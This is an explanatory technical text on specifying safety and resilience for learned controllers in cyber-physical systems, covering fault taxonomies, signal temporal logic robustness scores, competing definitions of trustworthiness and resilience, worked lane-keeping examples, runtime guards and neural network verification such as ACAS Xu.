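# Formal safety and resilience requirements for learned controllers in cyber-physical systems

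## Learned controllers in physical systems and the language of requirements

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on a physical process. Cars, aircraft, surgical robots, insulin pumps and chemical plants are examples. Engineers used to build the software in such systems entirely from written rules and equations for the physical process, but many now train part of it on data. A learned controller is one whose behaviour, or perception of the world, comes from such training.

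Training a driving controller produces no code that an inspector could read to find out what it does when snow covers the lane markings. People who must vouch for such a system therefore rely on requirements that state exactly what it must never do and how it must behave after a sensor or model fails. Roughly, a system is trustworthy if checkable evidence shows that it meets a requirement under stated assumptions, and resilient if it limits harm and recovers when those assumptions no longer hold. Both definitions require a description of the system, terms for what can go wrong, and a language precise enough to state the requirement.

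### The closed loop

Consider a car that keeps to its lane. A camera records the road, and a neural network turns each image into an estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre. A controller turns the estimate into a steering command, an actuator turns the wheels, and the car moves, so that the next image shows a slightly different road. This circle is the closed loop. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, writes it as three equations over time steps *k*:

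$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

The next state *x* of the physical process (position, heading, speed) depends on the present state, the command *u* and a disturbance *w*, such as a gust of wind. The sensor produces a measurement *y*, which depends on the state and on noise *v*. The controller π has no access to *x* itself, so it computes a command from a reference *r*, such as the lane centre, and an estimate x̂ of the state. Most of the problems with learned components come from the difference between x̂ and *x*.

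Several parts of the control loop can be learned. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an autonomous vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Perception builds a running model of the surroundings from depth sensors such as stereo cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Planning covers three time scales: the whole trip, the next few seconds and the next fraction of a second. Control issues steering, acceleration and braking commands every few milliseconds. Bulusu finds that machine learning is used mostly in perception and high-level planning. A learned perception network is part of the estimator that produces x̂, whereas a learned steering policy would replace π. The lane-keeping car's controller counts as learned because its estimator is learned, even though its steering law is conventional.

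Feedback normally corrects small errors, but it can also amplify them. Bulusu's survey opens with the RockDrone attack, which uses a single acoustic tone to make a drone's gyroscope resonate, without altering the software. The gyroscope then gives a biased reading of how fast the drone is turning, and the estimator passes the bias on to the attitude controller, which keeps correcting for a rotation that is not happening and destabilizes the drone. A controller that is provably stable at one sampling rate may also lose stability when an overloaded operating system delays its inputs.

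Bulusu notes that learned components are also highly sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the data they receive in use and the data they were trained on. More data would help, but Bagchi and colleagues expect data from physical systems to remain expensive to collect and label, with few examples of failures and hardly any of catastrophic ones.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of critical systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a taxonomy that Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2022) call a de facto standard in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. The definitions start from the service that a system or component delivers to whatever uses it. A failure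 is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

A frozen camera shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. Suppose the camera's software has a bug that, under a rare combination of conditions, stops new images from overwriting the old one. The bug is the fault, and it may lie dormant for years until those conditions activate it. The stale image in the camera's memory is the error. The failure occurs when the camera sends that image to the neural network as if it were new. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure a halt, because the output becomes constant, and they treat silence, in which no output arrives, as a special case. A timer can easily detect a missing image but not a frozen one, which arrives on schedule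 and looks like a normal view of the road.

The sequence then repeats one level up. Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one component as an external fault for the next, so the camera's failure becomes a fault for the perception network, whose estimate goes wrong, and so on around the loop until the car leaves its lane, which is a failure of the whole vehicle. An error may also disappear before it does any harm. For instance, the camera might freeze for two frames on a straight road before a fresh image overwrites the stale one. Some time usually passes between the first fault and the last failure, and any attempt at recovery has to happen within it.

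The model can also fail while the camera works perfectly. Suppose the car enters roadworks where old white lines and new yellow ones cross, a scene unlike anything in the training data. The network estimates with high confidence that the car is 0.1 m from the lane centre, when the true distance is 0.9 m. The taxonomy classes this as a content failure, since the estimate arrives on time but has the wrong value. The failure is also unsignalled, because no warning accompanies the estimate and the high confidence wrongly suggests that it is reliable.

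The fault is harder to locate. It could be the gap in the training data, a development fault that stayed dormant until this scene activated it, or it could equally be the specification, which never mentioned crossing lines. Avižienis and colleagues allow for the second reading, since by their definition a service can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification described the intended function badly. Such a specification would be an embarrassment in conventional software, but it is close to normal for a perception network because nobody can write down in full which images show a lane and where its centre is.

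Usage varies between papers. Bulusu applies "fault" to any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, "error" to the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and "failure" only to a breach of a safety-critical or mission-critical condition. Under these definitions, the frozen image is simply a fault. In the 2004 vocabulary, it is a failure of the camera and a fault in the vehicle, which is clumsier but requires the writer to name the component that failed.

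### Signal temporal logic

The requirement "the car must stay in its lane" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify how far the car may stray, when the rule starts to apply, or whether a brief excursion counts as a violation. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to state such requirements precisely for quantities that vary continuously over time.

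The simplest formula is a predicate, which compares a signal with a threshold. If *e* is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, counted positive to one side and negative to the other, then |e| ≤ 1 is a predicate, true at some moments and false at others. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine predicates in the usual way. Three further operators refer to time. Each carries an interval [a, b], counted from the moment *t* at which one evaluates the formula:

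- **always**, G[a,b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b;
- **eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more moments in that interval;
- **until**, φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂: φ₂ holds at some moment t′ in the interval, and φ₁ holds from t up to t′.

"Until" is the basic operator. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

Definitions of "φ₁ until φ₂" differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the moment t′ when φ₂ must hold. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) requires this, while *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) requires φ₁ to hold only before t′. The choice changes little for most formulas, but requirements on recovery need the 2022 definition. For example, under the 2013 definition, "the car is outside its band until it is inside"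 could never be true, because the car would have to be both outside and inside the band at t′.

Operators can also nest, and much of the language's usefulness comes from that. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from electronics. A signal *x* must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300. In STL:

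$$G\big(\,|x| < 6 \;\wedge\; (\uparrow\!trigger \rightarrow F_{[0,600]}\, G_{[0,300]}\, |x| < 1)\,\big)$$

The arrow before "trigger" marks the moment it switches on. The bound of 6 always applies, but the signal may exceed 1 for a while after each trigger, provided that it comes back and stays. A circuit designer wanted this formula, but a vehicle engineer would recognise the pattern. The formula also makes clear that only the beginning of the quiet stretch must fall within the 600 units, which the sentence in ordinary words leaves open. Sentences with more than one reading are common enough in control work that *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation method that preserves the ambiguity.

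### By how much a signal meets a formula

A true-or-false verdict discards information that an engineer needs. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, illustrate this with the condition x ≤ c. A value slightly above *c* and a value far above it both violate the condition, although noise or a rounding error might have caused the first violation. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had already proposed replacing the verdict with a number, which most authors call the robustness of the formula. "Score" is less ambiguous, since "robust" also describes a system that withstands disturbances.

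The score ρ follows from a few rules. For a lower threshold, x ≥ c, it is x − c. For an upper one, x ≤ c, it is c − x. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, because a joint requirement is only as secure as its weaker half, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is a long "and" that runs over every moment in the interval, so it takes the minimum over time. "Eventually" is a long "or" and takes the maximum. "Until" combines them:

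$$\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big)$$

In words: for each candidate moment of switching, take the worst score along the way, then choose the candidate that comes out best.

We can work through a small example by hand. The predicate |e| ≤ 1 means "e ≤ 1 and e ≥ −1". These two conditions have scores 1 − e and e + 1, and the smaller score is 1 − |e|. Suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the centre throughout and come within 0.25 m of it at some point, and that its offset, measured once a second, is as follows.

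| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset e (m) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score of \|e\| ≤ 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score of \|e\| ≤ 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

"Always |e| ≤ 1" scores 0.2, the minimum of its row, and "eventually |e| ≤ 0.25" scores 0.15, the maximum of its row. Their conjunction scores the smaller of the two, 0.15, so the car meets the whole requirement with 15 cm to spare. If the offset at 1 s had been 1.3 m, the first formula and the conjunction would both have scored −0.3, however well the car behaved at every other moment.

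Donzé and colleagues state the two properties that make the score useful. First, a positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, a negative score means that it violates the formula, and zero is inconclusive. Second, the size of the score is a tolerance. If a signal satisfies a formula with score ρ, every other signal that stays closer to it than ρ at all times also satisfies the formula. For example, suppose the offsets in the table are a network's estimates. If their error always stays below 0.15 m, the car's true path also meets the requirement. However, there is no such bound on a network's error in an unfamiliar scene.

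A score can be computed from a recording of the signals alone. Donzé and colleagues call this kind of checking monitoring and stress that it works on black boxes, with no model of the system. Their algorithm's running time grows linearly with the length of the recording. Monitoring suits neural networks, which rarely have a tractable formal model. However, a good score shows only that one run satisfies the formula. Showing that every possible run satisfies it requires verification, which is much harder.

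The score for "always" also depends only on the worst moment, so a car that strays to 1.3 m for a tenth of a second and one that stays there for twenty seconds both get −0.3. Donzé and Maler point out a similar problem with "eventually". A signal that is positive through most of the interval, one with a single short spike, and one that barely makes the deadline can all score the same if they reach the same peak. They propose a second measure, time robustness, which gives how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed. This is useful for questions about recovery, where time matters at least as much as distance.

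### Safety and liveness

Logicians distinguish safety properties, which use "always" to state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which use "eventually" to state that something good happens at some point. A single bad moment permanently refutes a safety property, but no finite recording can refute an open-ended liveness property, because the good event might still happen later. A requirement normally needs both kinds, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every safety property about lanes.

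Requirements with time bounds are sometimes classed as safety and sometimes as liveness. "Eventually, within 5 s" is a safety property on the strict definition, because once 5 s have passed without the event, the violation is permanent. Chen and colleagues nonetheless group bounded "eventually" formulas with liveness, as engineers commonly do. The word "safety" also has two meanings. Avižienis and colleagues use it to mean the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. In the logical sense, "the display never shows a negative speed" is also a safety property, even though violating it would harm nobody.

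Chen and colleagues point out that neither family of requirements is enough for a car that has drifted out of its lane. "Always in the lane" is already false and doesn't specify what should happen next. "Eventually in the lane" is true even if the car crosses the lane for only an instant and then runs into the ditch on the other side.

### A lane-keeping example

Chen and colleagues also use lane keeping to motivate their work. A neighbouring vehicle may crowd the car, and the technology is imperfect, so designers should plan for occasional lane departures. A version of this example with round numbers can be used to compare different definitions on the same events.

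A vehicle travels along a straight road at 10 m/s, and a neural network estimates its offset *e* from the lane centre. The vehicle should keep |e| ≤ 1 m, but this requirement is recoverable, so the vehicle may break it briefly if it returns within set bounds. It must also keep |e| ≤ 2 m, a hard limit that holds even during recovery. In STL, the hard limit is G(|e| ≤ 2), and |e| ≤ 1 is the condition the vehicle must return to.

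At time 0 the vehicle is at the lane centre with its heading off by 0.05 rad, just under three degrees, and the camera image freezes. The network keeps receiving the same picture and estimating zero, so the controller holds the wheel straight. The vehicle drifts sideways at 10 × sin 0.05, or about 0.5 m/s. The time needed to detect the failure depends on the design, so it is left open here. Once the failure is detected, handover to a simpler fallback controller that does not rely on the frozen image takes 0.2 s, during which the drift continues. The fallback then moves the vehicle back towards the centre at 0.5 m/s.

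These dynamics are much simplified. A real vehicle cannot reverse its sideways motion instantly, because it has to turn first and drifts further while turning. The example also ignores curves, tyres, changes of speed and the vehicle's width, and it assumes the fallback has another way of finding the lane, such as a second camera. Removing any of these simplifications would change the figures, mostly for the worse.

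Even so, no choice of formula removes the difficulty that the requirement concerns the true offset, which the vehicle cannot observe. If the vehicle computes the score of |e| ≤ 1 from the network's estimate, the result stays at 1, the best possible value, for as long as the image is frozen, while the true score falls by 0.5 every second.

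## Trustworthy and resilient: two different properties

Suppose an engineer proves that the lane-keeping vehicle stays within 1 m of the lane centre as long as its network's estimate is accurate to within 0.15 m. Then the camera image freezes, the estimate's error exceeds 0.15 m, and the vehicle drifts out of its lane. The proof is still correct, because it only covers errors up to 0.15 m. Definitions of "trustworthy" differ on whether such a vehicle qualifies, and definitions of "resilient" vary even more.

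### Definitions in standards and research

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. A trustworthy system must therefore do what stakeholders expect, and someone must be able to show that it does. A car that will never leave its lane meets only the first requirement if nobody can show that it never will.

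The same vocabulary has two entries for resilience. The governance entry defines it as the ability to "anticipate and adapt to, resist, or quickly recover from" a disruptive event. Because of the "or", a system that resists every event satisfies this definition without recovering from anything. The entry for technical systems defines it as a system's ability to keep working and stay intact when something changes inside or around it. The system may degrade gracefully where it has to, and the entry doesn't mention recovery.

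The 2004 taxonomy of faults, errors and failures, which Jean-Claude Laprie co-wrote, defined dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. In 2008, Laprie described resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", so by his definition a resilient system continues to deserve trust as things change. Mario Trapp, director of the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, stresses in *Understanding resilience* (2022) that these changes include those that nobody foresaw or could have foreseen.

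Trapp defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". His example is an ant colony moved to a new habitat, which survives by giving up its old structures and habits. A merely robust system would keep doing the same things, but more rigorously. He includes utility because customers pay for a machine that does something useful safely, not for safety alone. Trapp limits resilience to changes in a system's surroundings and classes component and programming faults under reliability. On this reading, roadworks with crossing lane markings would test a car's resilience, but a camera frozen by a software bug would test its reliability.

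The US standards institute NIST lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim et al., 2021) combines the several definitions of resilience in NIST's glossary into one. Under this definition, a resilient system prepares for disruptions, keeps its essential functions running through them, perhaps in a degraded state, and then recovers full capability "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". This sets a deadline for recovery, whereas the ISO/IEC governance entry uses only the word "quickly".

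In 2024, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to agree on terms. *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024) reports that they broadly understood resilience as the ability to "absorb disturbances and unexpected events" while keeping the system's essential properties. They reserved "antifragility" for a system's ability to improve its own resilience during operation. To make resilience measurable, one working group used the example of a robot that attends to patients in a hospital emergency department's waiting room. Its performance is the number of patients served per hour. After a disturbance, one can measure how long performance takes to settle again, how long it stays below an acceptable threshold, and the area between the threshold and the performance curve.

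ISO and IEC have since written a standard on resilience alone. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity" and notes that users may require something different under adversity than in normal operation. According to the draft, the term originally meant recovering from a disruption, later also withstanding one, and most recently also avoiding one. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), keeps all three meanings. A delivery drone that stays grounded whenever bad weather is forecast could therefore count as resilient without ever flying in a gust.

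The meaning of "robust" is no more settled. The ISO/IEC vocabulary adapts its definition from the AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under "any" circumstances. The vocabulary changes "any" to "a variety of", which is sensible because no machine could meet the original requirement. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found that the standards also disagree about how robustness relates to resilience and reliability. Robustness includes both in a 2020 ISO/IEC report and a draft of the terminology standard, but it is part of reliability in a draft quality model for AI systems. A survey of machine-learning testing treats robustness and resilience as the same property. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the three properties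 "is still not fully understood".

### Part of trustworthiness, or separate from it

These definitions imply two arrangements. In one, resilience is part of trustworthiness. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists it among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, along with safety, robustness, privacy and usability, and NIST does much the same. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes a British research programme on autonomous systems that makes resilience one of six focus areas of trust. The ISO/IEC draft calls resilience "one way in which a system can be regarded as dependable and trustworthy". It adds that every resilient system is dependable but that some dependable systems are not resilient, for example because their design takes no account of extreme stress. The introduction to the ISO/IEC (2022) terminology standard lists trustworthiness, robustness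 and resilience side by side as properties for comparing AI systems, without specifying whether resilience is part of trustworthiness.

There is a good reason to include resilience in "trustworthy", because people who work beside a machine expect it to cope with a broken sensor. But a single label doesn't show whether the weakness is in the evidence or in the behaviour. A machine with a sound proof but no means of coping with sensor failure would be labelled "not trustworthy", and so would a machine that copes well but that nobody has analysed. The first may need a brake, while the second needs an analysis.

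Other authors treat resilience as a separate property. Fraunhofer IKS insists that it is much more than a new name for dependability. *A Hierarchical Trajectory Model of Cyber Resilience in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint on industrial plants, calls resilience "not a settled concept" and traces its competing meanings to materials science, ecology, safety engineering and cybersecurity. It warns that a framework that treats robustness, adaptability, safety limits and recovery as equivalent can satisfy an auditor and still leave a plant vulnerable. In its model, the engineering determines how far performance falls, while the organisation's capacity to recover and adapt determines how long detection and recovery take. The safety limit applies throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make a related distinction when they ask analysts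 to consider both the loss event and the chances of recovery before and after a situation escalates.

Treating resilience separately from trustworthiness also has drawbacks. Manufacturers may not need evidence to call a machine resilient. Trapp's definition doesn't specify how to measure utility or which contexts count, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute a manufacturer's claim to have met it. And if trustworthiness no longer includes resilience, a supplier can truthfully call a machine trustworthy based on a guarantee whose conditions seldom hold.

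The two arrangements conflict less than they appear to. In the ISO/IEC definition, "verifiable" concerns how people know that the system meets expectations, and resilience is one of the things they may expect. A formal distinction can separate the quality of the evidence from the quality of the behaviour and still allow them to be combined.

### A working distinction

Let *S* be the closed loop and τ a run of it, meaning a complete record of its signals over time. A trustworthy claim about *S* consists of an assumption *A*, a guarantee *G* and evidence for the following statement:

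$$\text{for every run } \tau \text{ of } S: \qquad \tau \models A \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \models G$$

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and *G* is the guarantee, not the "always" operator of signal temporal logic. The assumption may concern the sensors, the learned model or the surroundings. The evidence may be a proof, a series of tests or a record of service, as long as other people can check it. If the statement is true but nobody has evidence for it, the system behaves well but the claim is not trustworthy.

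Logically, a run that violates *A* satisfies the statement no matter what happens in it. An unscrupulous designer could guarantee almost anything by choosing a narrow enough assumption, such as "the vehicle is parked". Even honest designers have trouble with assumptions. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, which asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. A driverless car can follow this rule only under some assumption about what the other driver might do, and its safety is in doubt if that driver does something else.

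Evidence that a system is trustworthy can also go out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, regard a system as trustworthy in a given use if its functioning over time complies with explicit requirements set in advance. They discuss deployed models that developers keep updating, so the same input may produce a different output after an update. A proof about a learned controller applies to one set of trained weights, so it does not cover the controller after retraining.

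Robustness fits the same form, where *A* allows disturbances up to a stated size, such as gusts of up to 10 m/s, and *G* is the ordinary requirement.

Resilience concerns runs in which *A* fails. Let *D* be the set of failures under consideration, *R* a recoverable requirement and *H* a hard limit. The system is resilient against *D* if every run with a failure from *D* meets three conditions:

- *H* holds at every moment, including during recovery;
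- the total loss with respect to *R* is at most *L*;
- the system satisfies *R* again within a time *T* of the failure.

The designers have to state *L* and *T* in advance, since otherwise any recovery at all would do. How long *R* must then stay satisfied is a further choice. There are several ways to measure loss. A simple one adds up the violation over time, using the score ρ of *R*:

$$\text{loss} = \int \max\big(0,\, -\rho_R(t)\big)\, dt$$

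For the lane-keeping vehicle, *R* is |e| ≤ 1 and *H* is |e| ≤ 2. Suppose detecting the frozen image takes 2.4 s. With the 0.2 s handover, the vehicle drifts for 2.6 s at 0.5 m/s and reaches an offset of 1.3 m. It leaves the 1 m band at 2.0 s and re-enters it at 3.2 s. Plotted against time, the offset beyond 1 m forms a triangle 1.2 s wide and 0.3 m high, which gives a loss of 0.18 metre-seconds. If the designers had set *L* at 0.5 metre-seconds and *T* at 5 s, the vehicle would count as resilient against this freeze.

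Trustworthiness therefore concerns the evidence for a claim, while resilience concerns what the system does, so a system can be resilient even if nobody has analysed it. A trustworthy claim can use the three conditions as its guarantee and include *D* in its assumptions, but those assumptions can still fail.

### Three constructed cases

A learned controller moves a robot arm next to a factory walkway, and an encoder reports the angle of its joint. Engineers prove that the arm stays inside its zone for any load up to 5 kg, as long as the encoder is accurate to 0.1 degrees. Then the encoder freezes at 30 degrees while the arm is moving to 40. The controller keeps driving the joint because the measured error stays at 10 degrees, and the arm swings out across the walkway.

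The engineers' claim is trustworthy in the working sense, and it remains so after the accident. The arm is also robust to loads and small encoder errors within the stated limits. It is not resilient, because nothing limits the excursion or brings the arm back. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines safety as not endangering people, property or the environment "under defined conditions". The arm is safe under the conditions of the proof, but those conditions don't cover the sensor failure that endangers someone on the walkway. The arm would probably fail the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, since the people nearby surely expect it not to hit them when one sensor breaks.

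The Boeing 737 MAX is a real case of this kind. Its automatic function MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor, and two aircraft crashed. They also claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. In their account, the failures all came from the requirements and from engineers' understanding of the environment and its hazards. If they are right, aviation's experience is a reason to check *A* for problems before checking the proof.

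A legged robot with a learned controller has regained its footing within two seconds after each of 500 pushes from different directions. Nobody can explain why it succeeds or say how hard a push it can take.

The robot's behaviour in the tests was resilient, but a claim that it recovers from every push up to a given strength would not be trustworthy. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for such records. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another *n* are about even. Applied to pushes, the rule gives the robot roughly an even chance of surviving the next 500, and only if they resemble the first 500. The record does support the weaker claim that, with 95% confidence, the robot falls after fewer than about 0.6% of pushes drawn at random from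 the same range. That claim is trustworthy because other people can check the tests and the arithmetic, but it does not cover harder pushes or icy floors.

This robot could also be called robust, depending on the requirement. If the requirement is "do not fall", the robot is robust because it met the requirement under every disturbance. If the requirement is "keep the torso within 10 degrees of upright", the robot is resilient because the pushes made it violate the requirement and it then recovered. Two laboratories could report the same 500 trials under different headings while agreeing on the facts. As for safety, the robot never fell, but letting it walk among small children would be rash without a justified bound.

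A driverless cart carries parcels along pavements. If its lidar fails, a simple circuit applies the brakes, and the cart stands still until a technician arrives. Engineers have proved that the cart always stops within 2 m if the brakes work and the pavement is level and dry.

This cart is safe wherever a stationary cart endangers nobody, and the claim about stopping is trustworthy. It isn't robust to the loss of its lidar, because a single fault ends its service. Whether it is resilient depends on the definition:

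| Definition | What it requires after a failure | Is the stopped cart resilient? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC vocabulary, entry for systems | Keep functions, degrade gracefully where necessary | Arguable: the stop is orderly, but no deliveries continue |
| ISO/IEC draft of 2024 | Provide the capability required under adversity | Yes, if users require only a safe stop |
| Burton and colleagues, baseline case | Stay within the safety boundary, even if utility falls to zero | Yes |
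| Burton and colleagues, "enhanced resilience" | Stay within the boundary and keep utility at the desired level | No |
| Eigner and colleagues, from NIST's glossary | Recover full capability in time for the mission | No |
| Fraunhofer IKS | Achieve as much utility as safety allows | Only if no safe way to continue existed |

The two Dagstuhl rows come from the seminar's working group on safety, which plotted risk and utility over time. The group's baseline was a resilient system whose utility falls to zero while its risk stays below a set maximum. The group pointed out that zero utility doesn't always mean zero risk. A parked cart is harmless, but an insulin pump that switches off leaves its patient without insulin, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

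Under the working distinction, the cart is not resilient if *R* is "the cart delivers parcels", because it never satisfies *R* again by its own means. It is resilient if *R* is "the cart is under control or stationary". Neither answer is wrong, but a buyer told only that the cart is resilient would not know which *R* the maker meant.

### Assuring the learned component or guarding it

In all three cases the claim was about the whole machine. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much of the evidence for such a claim should come from the learned component, and they contrast two perspectives. From what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers test, analyse, restrict or improve the learned component until they can claim some assurance in its behaviour. From the dependability perspective, engineers trust that component as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components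 that check its behaviour and keep it within acceptable limits.

Their label "trustworthiness" refers only to the learned component, so it is narrower than the working sense used for the three cases. A guarded system can be trustworthy as a whole even if nobody trusts the network inside it. Let *N* be the statement that a network's estimate is accurate to 0.15 m. An engineer taking the trustworthiness perspective argues that *A* and *N* together imply *G*, and collects evidence for *N*. One taking the dependability perspective removes *N* and shows that *G* follows from assumptions about the guard, its sensors and the vehicle.

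The case for guards rests on the confidence that critical systems need. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of the fleet, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one failure per billion flight hours. By their even-odds rule, showing through testing alone that a system meets this standard would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would still take more than a century. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand that driverless cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which would be at least as strict as the standard for airliners.

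Aircraft makers can meet such targets because they don't rely on testing alone. They know in near-complete detail how the critical software works, which gives them strong grounds to believe it contains no dangerous faults. With those grounds, *n* hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* further hours without failure. The makers also don't need confidence in the full billion hours on the first day. For the first year of service, when only a few aircraft are flying, they might need confidence in 100,000 hours, which would require 10,000 hours of testing. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next.

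A neural network provides no such starting point, because it consists of millions or billions of trained weights and has no code for an inspector to read. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider near-complete understanding of learned components infeasible, but a guard can be small enough to understand fully. They generalise this in their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, arguing that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another has to compensate. They criticise the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

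The argument for assuring the learned component starts from the guard's own need to perceive its surroundings. In a warehouse, a guard could find the lane from magnets in the floor, using a sensor that engineers fully understand. On a public road, a guard that keeps the vehicle within 2 m of the lane centre must first find the lane, and one that prevents collisions must recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this usually takes machine learning, so the guard needs its own network. If both networks learned from similar images, the same roadworks may cause errors in both, so assurance still requires evidence about at least one of them.

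A guard's interventions also interrupt the vehicle's work. If the network is often wrong, the guard has to intervene often, and the vehicle may spend much of its day safely stopped, like the delivery cart. A better network would let the vehicle do its job, though better evidence about the network would not remove the need for a guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that both perspectives are necessary and that real designs lie on a spectrum between them. They work near the dependability end and invite others to explore the rest. They envisage layered designs in which a first guard may use some machine learning, a simpler system guards the first, and the last layer is conventional engineering that needs no learned perception. A design's place on the spectrum depends on how much its safety argument relies on the learned parts. If it relies on them at all, the engineer has to state how much,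 for instance as a bound on the network's error, and that bound becomes one of the assumptions behind the whole guarantee.

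## Safety requirements under stated assumptions

Engineers can write a safety claim as "*A* implies *G*", where *A* is the set of assumptions and *G* is the guarantee, and can sometimes prove it. The claim may concern one component, such as a bound on a perception network's error, or the whole closed loop, such as "the vehicle never leaves its lane". A proof of the error bound does not prove that the vehicle stays in its lane.

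### Requirements on the network and on the loop

A requirement on a network *N* names a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad N(x) \in Y$$

The requirement concerns a single run of the network, so it does not involve time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call the input set *X* the pre-condition and the output set *Y* the post-condition. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement for every input in *X*, including untested ones. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

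A requirement on the closed loop names a set $X_0$ of starting states, a set *W* of disturbances, a set *U* of unsafe states and a time horizon *T*:

$$\text{for every run with } x(0) \in X_0 \text{ and } w(t) \in W: \quad x(t) \notin U \text{ for all } t \in [0, T]$$

Here the assumption covers much more: where the vehicle starts, how hard the wind blows, how accurate the sensors are, and how the vehicle responds to a command. A tool can analyze the vehicle only through equations of motion, so these equations are part of *A* too. The proof covers every run of the model, but it applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model describes the vehicle correctly.

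### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers first computed the advisories offline and stored them in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

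Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. Because these are physical quantities, requirements on the network are easy to write. Under one of the best known, the network must command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Such requirements made ACAS Xu a standard test for verification tools, and the 2026 competition still had 186 problems about its 45 networks.

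Even if a tool proves this requirement, the aircraft could still collide, because the requirement doesn't specify how early or sharp the turn must be. A second later the geometry has changed, and the network may command a turn the other way. Every advisory can therefore meet its own requirement while the sequence leads to a collision.

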